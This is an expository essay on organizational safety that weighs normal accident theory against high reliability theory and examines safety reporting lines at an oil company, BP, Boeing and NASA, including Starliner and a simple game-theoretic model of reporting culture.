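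This argument explains more of the worst disasters than normal accident theory does. Perrow himself held that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the Challenger space shuttle disaster were not normal accidents, because the people involved had made large, avoidable mistakes. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) says the same of the Fukushima nuclear disaster, whose operator admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He thought complexity and tight coupling had made such disasters worse but not caused them. Hopkins could accept nearly all of this, since it attributes the disasters to what managers and owners had reason to do.

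Pressure to save money can also produce tight coupling. The design that let the steam generators at Three Mile Island boil dry quickly also allowed the reactor to keep running when the turbine stopped, which avoided expensive downtime.

### The case for high reliability

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist, soon joined them. As *High reliability organizations* explains, they thought a well-designed organization could compensate for its members' weaknesses. They did not assume that people are perfectly rational.

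High-reliability researchers' best example was the aircraft carrier. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported on their time aboard several US Navy ships in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. Crews launched and landed jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Half the officers left each year, and almost the entire crew changed about every 40 months.

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but even the most junior sailor on deck must stop flight operations if he or she sees a danger. The sailor needs no permission and faces no penalty for a false alarm. Before each landing, crews adjust four engines that control the cables used to stop the aircraft, while as many as a dozen people listen in for mistakes. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the carrier Enterprise, which required about a million settings, and the ship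 had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting.

On this account, a shared culture coordinates what sailors do. Constant training gives them the same priorities and routines, so a sailor who acts alone will usually do what a commander would have ordered. The organization centralizes what it teaches but lets individual sailors act on their own. Weick proposed that other organizations could cope with complex technology in a similar way. According to AHRQ's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), a US government summary of his argument, he recommended better communication, more delegation and praise for reliability.

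The carriers are good evidence that culture can coordinate dangerous work, but their culture depends heavily on structure. When the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from one ship's preparation for deployment, the researchers saw greater risks to the crew and equipment, and morale suffered. Officers of the same rank also benefited when the whole unit did well, which gave them a reason to cooperate. And the sailor who can halt flights without punishment has a decision right as well as a set of values.

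Roberts later acknowledged in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that most research in the field selects organizations because they already seem reliable. Without comparing them with organizations that had similar habits but failed, we can't tell which habits matter. The original project also studied only parts of larger organizations, such as the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, and reliability in one part doesn't guarantee reliability across the company. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno in 2010.

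### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan also compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his study of American nuclear weapons. The armed forces seemed to offer good conditions for high reliability because they had strict training, generous funding and leaders with strong reasons to prevent an accident.

One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

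Perrow would point to the unplanned link between a fence and a squadron of fighters, while the Berkeley researchers could point to the officer who stopped the planes. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) objects that Sagan's near misses in general could show either how lucky the country was or how robust its defenses were. It adds that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in more than 60 years. This record is weaker evidence of robust defenses than it seems, because even if the chance of an accidental detonation were 1 percent a year, 60 years would more likely than not pass without one.

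The armed forces' responses to near misses are more informative, because the theories make different predictions about them. High reliability theory predicts that the forces would learn from near misses, but Sagan found that they often did not and sometimes drew lessons that made things worse. Perrow reports that group interests, production pressures and "macho" values often came before safety. These findings count against high reliability theory, but they do not show that an accident was inevitable. They also do not suggest that a strong culture is always safe, since loyalty to a unit can be a reason to hide its mistakes.

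### What survives

Dulac and colleagues criticize both schools from an engineer's point of view. They argue that the reliable organizations were not the kind Perrow had in mind. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with few connections between them and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, a carrier can delay or divert its planes. The Berkeley researchers themselves said that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing."

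The junior sailor's authority is also limited to calling a halt. A halt is usually safe in peacetime, so the Navy can let everyone order one, but letting everyone start operations would be much riskier. More local initiative would not have helped at Zeebrugge, where many local decisions combined to create the danger.

This reply to the high reliability school is persuasive for carriers and air traffic control, but it doesn't account for the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which used the technology that worried Perrow most. Dulac and colleagues also cite the grounding of the carrier Enterprise as evidence of how combat affects reliability. Rochlin and colleagues say the grounding happened off San Diego and may have been partly due to a demanding exercise.

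Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also make a system simpler, for example by using a less hazardous material or connectors that fit only the right socket. The criticism is partly unfair, because Perrow did recommend simpler and more loosely coupled designs, and he noted that air traffic control had become safer this way. But he was too quick to condemn whole industries. He reported that Canada's reactors were said to be safer and more forgiving than American ones, though less efficient, which suggests that much of the danger lies in the particular design.

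Leveson and colleagues add that Perrow's categories predict accident rates badly. For instance, he classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash. He also admitted that he might have judged a system's complexity partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Wolf and Berniker's study of the petroleum industry avoids this problem by measuring complexity and coupling directly, and Perrow cites it as support for his theory.

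The advice to reduce complexity and coupling survives criticism of Perrow's theory because his engineering critics agree with it. After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox arranged for its reactors to shut down whenever the turbine did, so that they relied less on the relief valve. This gave up the commercial advantage of the original design. Releasing an AI model in stages similarly leaves time to find problems before they spread. Slack costs money, however, and Shavell's model implies that an owner who won't bear the full cost of an accident will spend too little on slack, an incentive that a safety campaign doesn't change.

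Loose coupling also slows the spread of warnings. Three Mile Island had few links with Davis-Besse, and its operators never learned what had happened there. Aviation had a similar problem in 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misinterpreted a confusing map and instructions from air traffic control. United Airlines had already warned its pilots about the hazard through an internal reporting program, but TWA had no such program.

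The American aviation regulator had set up a national program for reporting mistakes in the late 1960s and promised not to punish people who used it, but pilots and controllers did not support it. After the crash, the regulator tried again. This time NASA supervised the program, an outside contractor ran it, and people who reported mistakes were guaranteed immunity except in extreme cases. The new program eventually received more than 4,000 reports a year. The crash may have made pilots more willing to report, but they also had much less to fear from the people who read their reports.

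## Reporting lines for safety engineers

Pilots could send their reports to people who had no power over their careers. A company engineer who finds a hazard usually has to report it to a manager, who may also decide the engineer's next pay rise.

### What a reporting line controls

A reporting line connects employees to the person who chooses them for the job, sets their goals, judges their work and can overrule them. That person usually also controls their budget and has a large say in their pay and promotion. In a company with several business units, a safety engineer can report to the manager of a unit, who is also responsible for output and costs, or to a safety executive at head office. Some companies try to do both, an arrangement called a matrix.

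An engineer in a matrix has two bosses who are equal in theory. But usually only one of them appoints and appraises the engineer, and the other has much less influence, according to *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* by Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo. Organization charts show the strong connection as a solid line and the weak one as a dotted line.

| | Full line to unit manager, dotted line to head office | Full line to head office, dotted line to unit manager |
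|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and appraises the engineer | Unit manager | Safety executive |
| Purpose of the dotted line | Head office gives advice if the unit asks | The engineer provides technical services to the unit |
| Risk to an engineer who delays production | A poor appraisal from the manager whose output suffers | Friction with colleagues in the unit |

An engineer with a full reporting line to a safety executive can stop something only if the company separately grants that right. Without it, the engineer can object freely, but the company can ignore the objections. An engineer who has a veto but reports to a commercial boss may be afraid to use it.

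### An oil company with dotted lines

Monteiro and colleagues studied an unnamed oil and gas company in 2016 and 2017. The safety manager of each operating unit had a full reporting line to the unit's general manager and a dotted line to head office. The company was able to centralize a function, since it gave its human resources staff a full line to head office when it reorganized them at about the same time.

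Two of the company's production facilities each had a spare pump out of service in a safety system. Facility A had two pumps and needed one, while Facility B had three and needed two. A's staff decided that the risk had changed, analyzed it, and paid for a temporary external supply. B's staff decided that nothing had changed, because the two remaining pumps could meet demand. B ran for almost two months without extra protection, and head office took no part in the decision. The regulator discovered the difference and shut B down.

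Monteiro and colleagues did not calculate which facility was in more danger, but a rough estimate is possible. If each pump independently fails one time in 100 when needed, taking the spare out of service raised the chance that A's system would fail from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. B's rose from about 3 in 10,000 to about 2 in 100, because it now needed both remaining pumps to work. On these assumptions, the staff at B, who did nothing, faced about twice the risk that led their colleagues at A to buy a backup.

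Head-office engineers also wrote the company's technical standards, but each unit could approve its own waivers (formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement). A revised standard required a gas separator, which normally feeds a flare, for one kind of work on wells. One unit had contracted for only a limited number of flares. Instead of changing the contract, its staff did their own analysis of running the separator without a flare, which would release gas into the air. The case ended in an accident that severely injured two operators.

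When units did ask for advice, they sometimes "shopped around" between two groups of experts for the answer they wanted. If each expert mistakenly approves 20 percent of unsafe proposals, and their mistakes are independent, a unit that can ask both will get approval for 36 percent of its unsafe proposals. The experts had to meet informally to compare the questions people were asking them.

These cases show how a dotted line can fail, but not how often it does. The researchers chose the company because its safety function was highly decentralized, and they had no centralized company for comparison. The staff at facility A also made a careful decision under the same structure as facility B. A decentralized company can have many careful units, but head office may not find out about a careless one in time.

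### BP before and after Deepwater Horizon

Hopkins argues in *Organising for Safety* that decentralized structures allow profit and production to take precedence over safety. BP is his main example. According to Engineers Ireland, the process safety manager at BP's Texas City site reported to a health, safety and environment manager rather than to the head of the site. That manager knew little about process safety and concentrated on personal injuries, so warnings about explosions had to pass through someone with little interest in them.

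BP still had a similar problem in 2010. Hopkins's *Why ‘safety cultures’ don’t work* describes safety experts there who had little power and answered to commercial managers. When an engineer in a business unit proposed a better practice, the local manager could weigh it against production and cost before any senior engineer had judged its technical merits.

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, BP created a central Safety and Operational Risk function. Its specialists worked inside the operating units but reported through their own line to the top of the company. They also had "defined intervention rights", so they could do more than advise. In an interview with Kerin in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Hopkins recommends this design to other companies. He adds that more senior people in the safety line should appraise the specialists, and that nobody in that line should be eligible for a bonus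 based on production, profit or cost reduction.

The contrast between the old and new BP is less clear than Hopkins suggests. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), BP separated engineering from operations in its Gulf of Mexico exploration unit in early April 2010, less than three weeks before the blowout. Until then, the engineers and operations staff for each well had reported to the same manager. Afterward they had separate managers, and the lowest-ranking manager over both groups was the head of drilling and completions for the whole Gulf.

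John Guide, who led operations for the well, told investigators that decisions had been easier and faster under the old structure. Three days before the blowout, he complained in an email about "paranoia" among the engineering leaders, asked what his authority was, and wrote, "I do not know what I can and can't do." The commission's lawyers found that BP's handling of authority had caused confusion, but they did not judge whether the new structure was better.

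This does not refute Hopkins, because the two lines still met inside the business unit, and the engineers had no route to the top that was independent of the people responsible for drilling. The structure was also less than three weeks old, so the episode mostly shows how disruptive a reorganization can be. But it does show that a company that separates engineers from operations also has to specify who decides when they disagree.

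Hopkins told Kerin that BP's later change brought "a significant improvement in process safety", but the interview gives no figures. Even a large fall in leaks would be hard to attribute to reporting lines, because BP changed its bonuses at about the same time. Hopkins also says that companies are often very good in the years after an accident, until memories fade and people move on. That alone could explain an improvement at BP. A stronger test would be whether BP's process safety stayed better than that of similar companies long after the people who remembered the blowout had left.

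### Boeing's incomplete separation

Some Boeing engineers have an additional conflict of interest because they work for the company and the regulator at once. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees carry out part of its certification work, and it gave Boeing's commercial and defense businesses this authority in 2009. More than 1,000 Boeing employees, called unit members, approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays them, although the law requires them to act independently of the company when they do this work.

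Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. At the time, Boeing's engineers answered mainly to the business leaders of their airplane programs, who were responsible for cost and schedule. In 2019 the board decided that all engineers would report up to the chief engineer, who reported directly to the chief executive. In 2021 Boeing separated the office that manages the unit members from the design engineers and the business units.

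Congress ordered a review by outside experts (Koenig, 2024), who interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA and published their findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. They concluded that the 2021 restructuring had left managers fewer opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them. But some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures also still described the old structure.

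Managers could still punish unit members through salaries and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed. The supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career took part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the FAA. Elsewhere, a manager could both appraise employees and investigate safety reports from the same chain of command. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their leaders treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't requested.

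FAA staff described cases in which their own managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the agency's oversight team, without consulting either. A better reporting line inside Boeing could not have prevented this problem.

The FAA panel collected good evidence of how the new structure worked day to day, but weaker evidence of its effects. Interviews can establish that people feared retaliation, but not how often retaliation happened. Boeing gave the panel no measurements of whether its changes were working, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the changes. The chief executive, who headed the new engineering reporting line, also had little pay tied to safety, since product safety made up about 4 percent of the executives' annual bonus for 2022.

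On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts that hold the plug in place. Workers had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded its removal.

This was a failure in production, so it is not good evidence that the engineers' new reporting line had failed. It does show how much that line did not cover. Moving engineers under a chief engineer does not change the mechanics' schedule or improve their records, and an independent inspector cannot help much if the factory has no record of the job. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, which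 include finishing the change in reporting lines and updating the procedures.

### The case for keeping safety in the line

Critics of separate safety departments think these departments tend to lose touch with the work and then lose influence. David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, had to consider this problem when congressional staff asked him how NASA should organize safety after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In *How to design a safety organization*, Woods (2012) calls it "cold water and an empty gun". Safety staff pour cold water on production by raising doubts, but have nothing to offer when managers ask how to fix a problem without missing their targets. Managers then keep them away from real decisions and leave them to compile irrelevant statistics. Giving safety staff a place in senior management can make this worse if it takes them further from the work.

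Both BP and Boeing show signs of this. The team drilling BP's well in the Gulf asked an in-house expert to help redesign the cement job, but did not consult the expert in the six days before the blowout. The expert saw no laboratory results for the cement until afterward. At Boeing, unit members and other engineers hesitated to discuss whether a design met the rules, partly because a heated discussion could look like interference. The barrier that protected the unit members' independence also made it harder for them to help colleagues get the design right.

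In *Safety and Organizational Design Factors*, Lauver and Trank (2012) surveyed top managers at 54 American organizations and compared their answers with injury records. Organizations that gave responsibility for safety to lower levels had fewer injuries. Lauver and Trank's explanation is that people close to the work know its hazards and can react at once, while information gets distorted on its way up a hierarchy.

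The sample is small, and organizations that are already safer may feel able to delegate more. The study also measured workplace injuries, not major accidents. A crew can learn about slippery floors from experience, but most crews will never see a blowout, so local knowledge is less useful for preventing one. Like Hopkins, Lauver and Trank warn that delegation can reduce attention to safety if the company judges and rewards people for output.

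Another objection is that line managers may stop treating safety as their own responsibility if a separate department handles it. Rasmussen expected changes in regulation to solve this problem. In 1997 he observed that regulators were replacing detailed rules, which took six to ten years to write, with general objectives such as keeping a workplace free of recognized hazards. Companies then had to decide how to meet those objectives. He predicted that safety would become one of several criteria in every operating decision, and that line management would absorb the work of the separate safety organization, making it obsolete.

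Delegation lets the people who know the circumstances make the detailed rules. But by Rasmussen's own account, these people's efforts to save money also move work toward danger. He recognized that delegation would work only if managers had clear objectives and accurate information about the state of their plant. The pumps are an example of what can go wrong otherwise. The oil company had set a general objective, to analyze any change that increased risk, but left each unit to decide whether a change had done so, and Facility B's staff decided that none had.

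Sharing responsibility widely can also leave nobody responsible. After the blowout, one BP engineer did not know who had to make sure the team followed the company's drilling safety standards. A manager said it was more a case of "we are all accountable".

### When separation works

A safety function needs to be independent of line management but close enough to the work to know what is going on. Woods says it should be independent, involved, informed and informative, and admits that these requirements conflict. BP's later design is a sensible compromise, because the specialists work in the unit but someone outside it appraises them. In a companion paper, Monteiro and colleagues also recommend a more centralized and independent safety function for companies that otherwise remain decentralized.

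Boeing's experience suggests that when a safety engineer's reporting line moves to a new manager, control of pay, appraisal and daily supervision has to move too. If the old manager still controls any of them, the engineer still has a reason to keep that manager happy. The company also has to state which decisions belong to the safety function and who settles disputes, or it risks the confusion that occurred at BP's well. Woods would put the safety function in charge of technical standards, waivers and reviews of whether a system is ready to operate. Making these routine decisions keeps its staff involved in the work. Line managers can remain responsible for running their units safely, just as they remain responsible for spending when a finance department checks the accounts.

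Woods adds that the safety function needs its own budget, some of which it can spend on helping units fix problems. Its leaders should answer to people outside the normal chain of command, who should also choose them. He expects senior managers to try to dominate the function from time to time, most likely when production pressure is high. That is when safety spending is most needed and hardest to afford, so a company that waits until then to set the budget will probably make it too small.

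## Independent technical authority at NASA

Woods was advising on NASA, where the people who checked the space shuttle's safety depended on the shuttle program for funding. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia wanted an independent technical authority instead, a group of engineers who own the technical requirements and decide on every waiver, with managers and a budget separate from the program's. NASA set one up, then redesigned it within about a year.

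### A launch date and a dependent safety office

On Columbia's last flight, a piece of insulating foam that broke off the fuel tank hit and damaged a wing 81.9 seconds after launch. Foam had hit shuttles many times before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

Part of the problem was NASA's plan to launch an important section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004. In 2001 the station was late and over budget, and NASA had to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. By late summer 2002, delays had used up the slack, and NASA would have to launch 10 shuttle flights in less than 16 months to meet the deadline. In program managers' monthly briefings to NASA's administrator, more than half of the slides typically concerned the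 days to spare before this launch. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. To regain time, managers reduced the requirements for structural inspections and had staff work through the winter holidays.

Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue schedule pressure, but their staff disagreed, and the board sided with the staff. The response to an earlier foam loss shows how the schedule could affect safety work. In October 2002, another shuttle's tank lost foam from the same part that Columbia's later did. Managers asked for the cause and a remedy, but set the deadline after the next planned launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's.

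The safety staff were in a weak position to object. Shuttle managers "bought" safety services from NASA's centers, so the amount of checking depended on what the program was willing to pay for. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the center, the program and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own work before each launch.

The program also controlled its own waivers. It had waivers for 3,233 components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and more than 36 percent of these waivers had not been reviewed in 10 years.

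After the foam hit Columbia, engineers asked for pictures of the damage. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. The safety staff who attended the meetings were largely silent. The board attributed their silence to a lack of resources and technical capability independent of the program.

After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create an independent safety office. NASA created the office, but most safety work still depended on the programs for funding. Government auditors objected to this arrangement in 1990, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same problem in 2003.

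### What the board recommended

The board considered improving NASA's policies and procedures, and it considered grounding the shuttle. It decided that a change of structure had the best chance of success, and recommended a technical authority that would:

- maintain the technical standards and be the only body that could waive them;
- run the system of hazard reports;
- decide what counted as an anomaly;
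- verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch.

Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. These powers match the failures fairly closely. In October 2002, for example, program managers declined to classify the foam loss as an anomaly, although they had done so for earlier losses from that part of the tank. The board's plan would have taken that decision away from them.

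The board's models included the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Another was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks Air Force rockets before launch. Rockets launched under that system failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Part of the gap may exist because the Air Force bought better rockets or spent more on preparing them. The board also chose organizations known for their success, a weakness that Roberts acknowledged in research on high reliability.

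The recommended headquarters funding would free the authority from the shuttle's program manager, but the pressure to launch by February 2004 had come from headquarters. An administrator who wanted to meet a launch date could still pressure the engineers, because headquarters would control their budget. The director of the Navy's reactor program serves for at least eight years, which gives some protection against such pressure, but the board's recommendation for NASA included no similar term.

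The board also warned that an organization's culture can persist through reorganizations. If it does, people at NASA might behave much as before even if the agency adopted the whole design.

### Warrant holders and trusted agents

In a follow-up review, NASA accepted that its safety and engineering organizations lacked authority and independence. A new body, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, started quickly. Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004) reports that the center handled 49 requests in six months on a budget of $45 million, and that it could stop a flight. But the center was separate from the technical authority, whose details NASA was still working out in May 2004.

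Under the plan NASA issued in March 2005, the agency's chief engineer was responsible for technical standards and policy. Senior engineers called technical warrant holders worked under the chief engineer, and each was responsible for a particular system or subject. A warrant holder for a system approved its technical requirements and any changes to them. Warrant holders had their own managers and budgets, so a project manager who disliked a decision could not cut their funding.

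The warrant holders could not examine everything themselves, so they relied on "trusted agents", engineers who gathered and analyzed information for them. The trusted agents also worked for the projects, so an agent who found a problem might create work or delay for a project that depended on that same agent to meet its schedule. The warrant holders also relied on safety analyses by NASA and contractor staff outside the authority. Dulac and colleagues, the MIT group that had modeled the loss of Columbia, pointed out that this made the authority less independent in practice, because the quality of its decisions depended on the information it was given.

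### Four ways to fail

NASA asked the MIT group how it could tell whether the authority was working. The researchers began with four ways in which it might fail:

- it approves something unsafe;
- it forbids something safe;
- it takes too long to decide;
- it decides well, but its decisions have too little effect on how NASA designs, builds and operates spacecraft.

The second and third failures also matter for safety, because an authority that often delays good work will lose the support it needs to delay dangerous work.

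The researchers then applied the four failures to each part of NASA involved in safety decisions, which produced a list of 250 risks. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis for NASA’s Constellation* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of the chief engineer's responsibility for maintaining technical standards. NASA might never write the standards, write inadequate ones, weaken them under pressure, or fail to update them as conditions changed.

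About three-quarters of these risks corresponded to something in the group's computer model of the shuttle program. The researchers ran the model 200 times over a simulated 1,000 months, each time randomly raising or lowering the settings that described the authority by up to 30 percent.

In more than 75 percent of the runs, the authority reduced risk for a long time. It became highly effective almost immediately, then slowly grew less effective as people came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere. Its effectiveness eventually leveled off, and risk stayed low.

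The other runs began just as well. But the authority lacked enough resources, support or staff, and it soon began to lose influence. Past a certain point, the decline reinforced itself and accidents became frequent. NASA then put more money into safety, but by then the authority had lost so much credibility that it could do little with the money. Its overwhelmed staff issued many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

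These results describe a model, so the 75 percent is not NASA's chance of success. It depends on the starting values the researchers chose and on their decision to vary them by 30 percent. If the real authority had half the staff they assumed, none of the 200 runs would describe it. Like the group's earlier models, this one reflects its makers' beliefs about how organizations decay. The simulated period of 1,000 months is also 83 years, while the shuttle flew for only 30.

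Success and failure looked alike at first, so NASA could not have told from a review after a promising first year whether the authority would succeed or fail.

In the later study, the group modeled the development of new spacecraft, drawing on interviews with 44 NASA employees. In the model, enforcing the schedule very aggressively changed the completion time by less than 2 percent but made the finished system much less safe. Giving safety staff more power made the system much safer and took slightly more time and money. If real projects behave like the model, schedule pressure does little even for a manager who cares only about the schedule.

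### Warning signs

The trusted agents' workload could start a collapse. When more problems need investigating, the agents first work faster. If their workload keeps growing, they cut corners, so some of their fixes don't work. Those problems return and add to the workload.

Suppose the agents can properly investigate 20 problems a month and 18 normally arrive. In one bad month 30 arrive, which leaves 10 unfinished. The agents can clear only two extra a month, so they need five months to catch up. If poor or late fixes cause more than two additional problems a month during that time, the agents never catch up. Dulac and colleagues thought this bottleneck was a reason to spread technical decisions among more people.

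In the simulation, waivers accumulated only once risk was already rising fast, because staff resorted to them after becoming overwhelmed. The Columbia board treated a growing number of waivers as a sign of trouble, but a manager who waited for that sign would be too late to prevent the collapse. A large stock of old waivers would still be worth clearing.

The number of problems under investigation rose at about the same time as risk did, so it gave an earlier warning. But a low number could mean that there are few problems or that nobody is telling the warrant holders about them. The researchers suggested checking the number against NASA's separate database of reported problems. That would help only if the database were complete, and the Columbia board had found that the database included foam strikes only when managers had declared them anomalies.

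The most promising early sign was whether the authority could keep recruiting the best engineers. Employees know which jobs carry prestige, so good engineers will avoid an authority that managers have begun to ignore. NASA could track job applications, turnover and the quality of new recruits long before an accident. The Columbia board's finding that careers in safety had lost prestige at NASA before the accident gives this some support outside the model. But recruitment can also fall because another employer pays more, so NASA would need to ask engineers why they were turning the job down.

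### The redesign

NASA did not keep the warrant-holder scheme long enough to test these predictions. By the summer of 2005, the MIT researchers were warning that their model of the authority needed updating because NASA was changing so quickly. A new administrator had arrived, and the agency was reorganizing to develop new spacecraft. A 2006 chart shows technical authority running from the chief engineer to the chief engineers of individual programs and projects, and to the heads of engineering disciplines at the centers. NASA later settled on three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine.

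With a chief engineer inside each project, someone with authority should know what is going on there, as Woods wanted. But the engineer also works among colleagues who are trying to meet a deadline.

The shuttle returned to flight in the summer of 2005. That August, seven members of the group overseeing the return wrote separately that the group's item-by-item assessments might give a misleading impression of accomplishment. According to *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005), NASA had first called some goals mandatory, then relaxed them when they proved hard to meet.

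The shuttle then made 22 more flights without losing another crew before it retired. This is only weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate there was about a two-in-three chance that the next 22 would all return safely.

The evidence on whether people spoke up is better, but mixed. After an astronaut had trouble seeing and breathing on a spacewalk, investigators found that staff had come to accept early signs of trouble as normal. The space station program asked the NASA Engineering and Safety Center for an independent study. For that study, *Best Practices for Organizational Resilience in the International Space Station (ISS) Program* (Holbrook, Nemeth and colleagues, 2025), researchers interviewed 17 people and watched operations. Staff felt encouraged to give their views, but they also felt pressure to "stay quiet" because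 of what they saw as mixed messages from the program's leaders. The sample was small and included only people involved in live flight operations. The request for the study does show that the program was willing to invite outside criticism, though the researchers delivered their report in 2017 and NASA didn't publish it until 2025.

### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule is a more recent test of NASA's independence under schedule pressure. NASA wanted two companies that could carry astronauts to the space station, and SpaceX was already doing so. After an earlier uncrewed Starliner test went wrong, reviewers found organizational as well as technical problems. NASA examined its own oversight and made a plan to improve it, and Boeing promised to give its engineering board more authority.

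Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024. Several thrusters failed as it approached the station, but it regained control and docked. The planned eight-day visit turned into months of tests, according to Aerospace America. NASA sent the capsule home without its crew that September, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

In February 2026, NASA released an independent investigation and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of what could have happened (NASA, 2026). The investigators found "hardware failures, qualification gaps, leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" (Smithsonian Magazine) and described leaders as "overly risk-tolerant", according to Central Florida Public Media (2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

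Isaacman's most important admission, quoted in Behind the Black, was that NASA had let the goal of having two providers "influence engineering and operational decisions". An independent technical authority is supposed to prevent such influence. After the flight, NASA initially failed to declare a serious mishap, which Isaacman blamed on internal pressure to keep Boeing on board and flights on track (ClickOrlando, 2026).

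On this evidence, independence did not hold reliably. It didn't fail completely, since NASA brought the capsule home empty and gave up the chance of a successful crewed test. That decision probably mattered most for the astronauts' safety, and it went against the goal of having two providers.

A programmatic goal can lead managers to overrule engineers, and it can lead engineers to keep doubts to themselves or to want the goal as much as the managers do. A separate budget helps most with the first two problems. It does much less about the third, and Isaacman also announced changes in leadership.

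Having two providers was also a goal of NASA as a whole, much as the February 2004 launch date had been. Technical authorities who answer to the administrator have some protection from a project manager, but little from pressure to meet a goal that the administrator shares. After three astronauts died in a fire in 1967, Congress set up a panel that reports on NASA's safety from outside the chain of command. The panel can only advise, so it cannot stop a launch.

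## Whether culture has effects of its own

NASA can give its engineers a separate budget, but engineers who want a launch as much as their managers do won't use that budget to object. This shared outlook might be a product of the organization's structure, or culture might have effects of its own. In that case, two groups with the same pay, rules, staffing and reporting lines will sometimes behave differently because their members expect different things of one another. This is hard to test because groups with different expectations usually also have different managers, histories or budgets.

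### How the same incentives can lead to different conduct

The economist David Kreps worked out how this could happen in a paper he presented in 1984. He wanted to explain corporate culture with the ordinary tools of economics. As Itoh (2016) explains in *A Retrospective*, Kreps began from the fact that no employment contract can cover every event. When something unforeseen happens, one side, usually the employer, has to decide what to do. Workers accept this if the employer has a reputation for fairness and wants to keep it. But to tell whether the employer has kept its side of the bargain, they also need to know what counts as fair in a situation nobody has met before.

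Kreps's solution is a simple principle that everyone knows and can apply to new cases. For example, "Nobody suffers for stopping a job they think is dangerous" would apply to a worker who stops because of a strange noise that no manual mentions. He defined corporate culture as partly the principle and partly the means of communicating it.

More than one principle could serve this purpose, and incentives may not determine which one a company ends up with. Game theorists call an option a "focal point" if people choose it because they expect others to. *Cultural Contingency and Economic Function* gives the example of people who have lost each other and go to the meeting place that seems most conspicuous.

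In a simple model of how this applies to safety, each member of a crew decides whether to report odd instrument readings. For the person reporting, the drawbacks are lost time and an annoyed supervisor, which together amount to c. Managers ignore a lone report but respond when many people report, so the benefit to that person is 6q, where q is the share of colleagues who also report. A crew member is better off reporting if 6q is greater than c.

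| Cost of a report (c) | Share of colleagues who must report before it pays | What the crew can settle into |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Even everyone is not enough | Silence |
| 2 | More than a third | Silence or reporting |
| −1 (the company rewards reports) | None | Reporting |

When filing a report lowers a crew member's payoff by 2, two crews with identical pay and supervisors can behave in opposite ways, and nobody in either crew has a reason to change. This difference is the independent effect of culture, but it occurs only in the middle row of the table, and organizational structure determines which row a crew is in.

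In the model, if a safety campaign persuades more than a third of a silent crew to start reporting, the others have a reason to join them, and the habit can continue after the campaign ends. In the earlier equation for drift, by contrast, the benefit of a campaign wore off because cost pressure never stopped. Damage can also stay hidden. If the burden of reporting rises from 2 to 5, a crew in which everyone reports will carry on as before, but a few discouraged members will then be enough to silence the rest.

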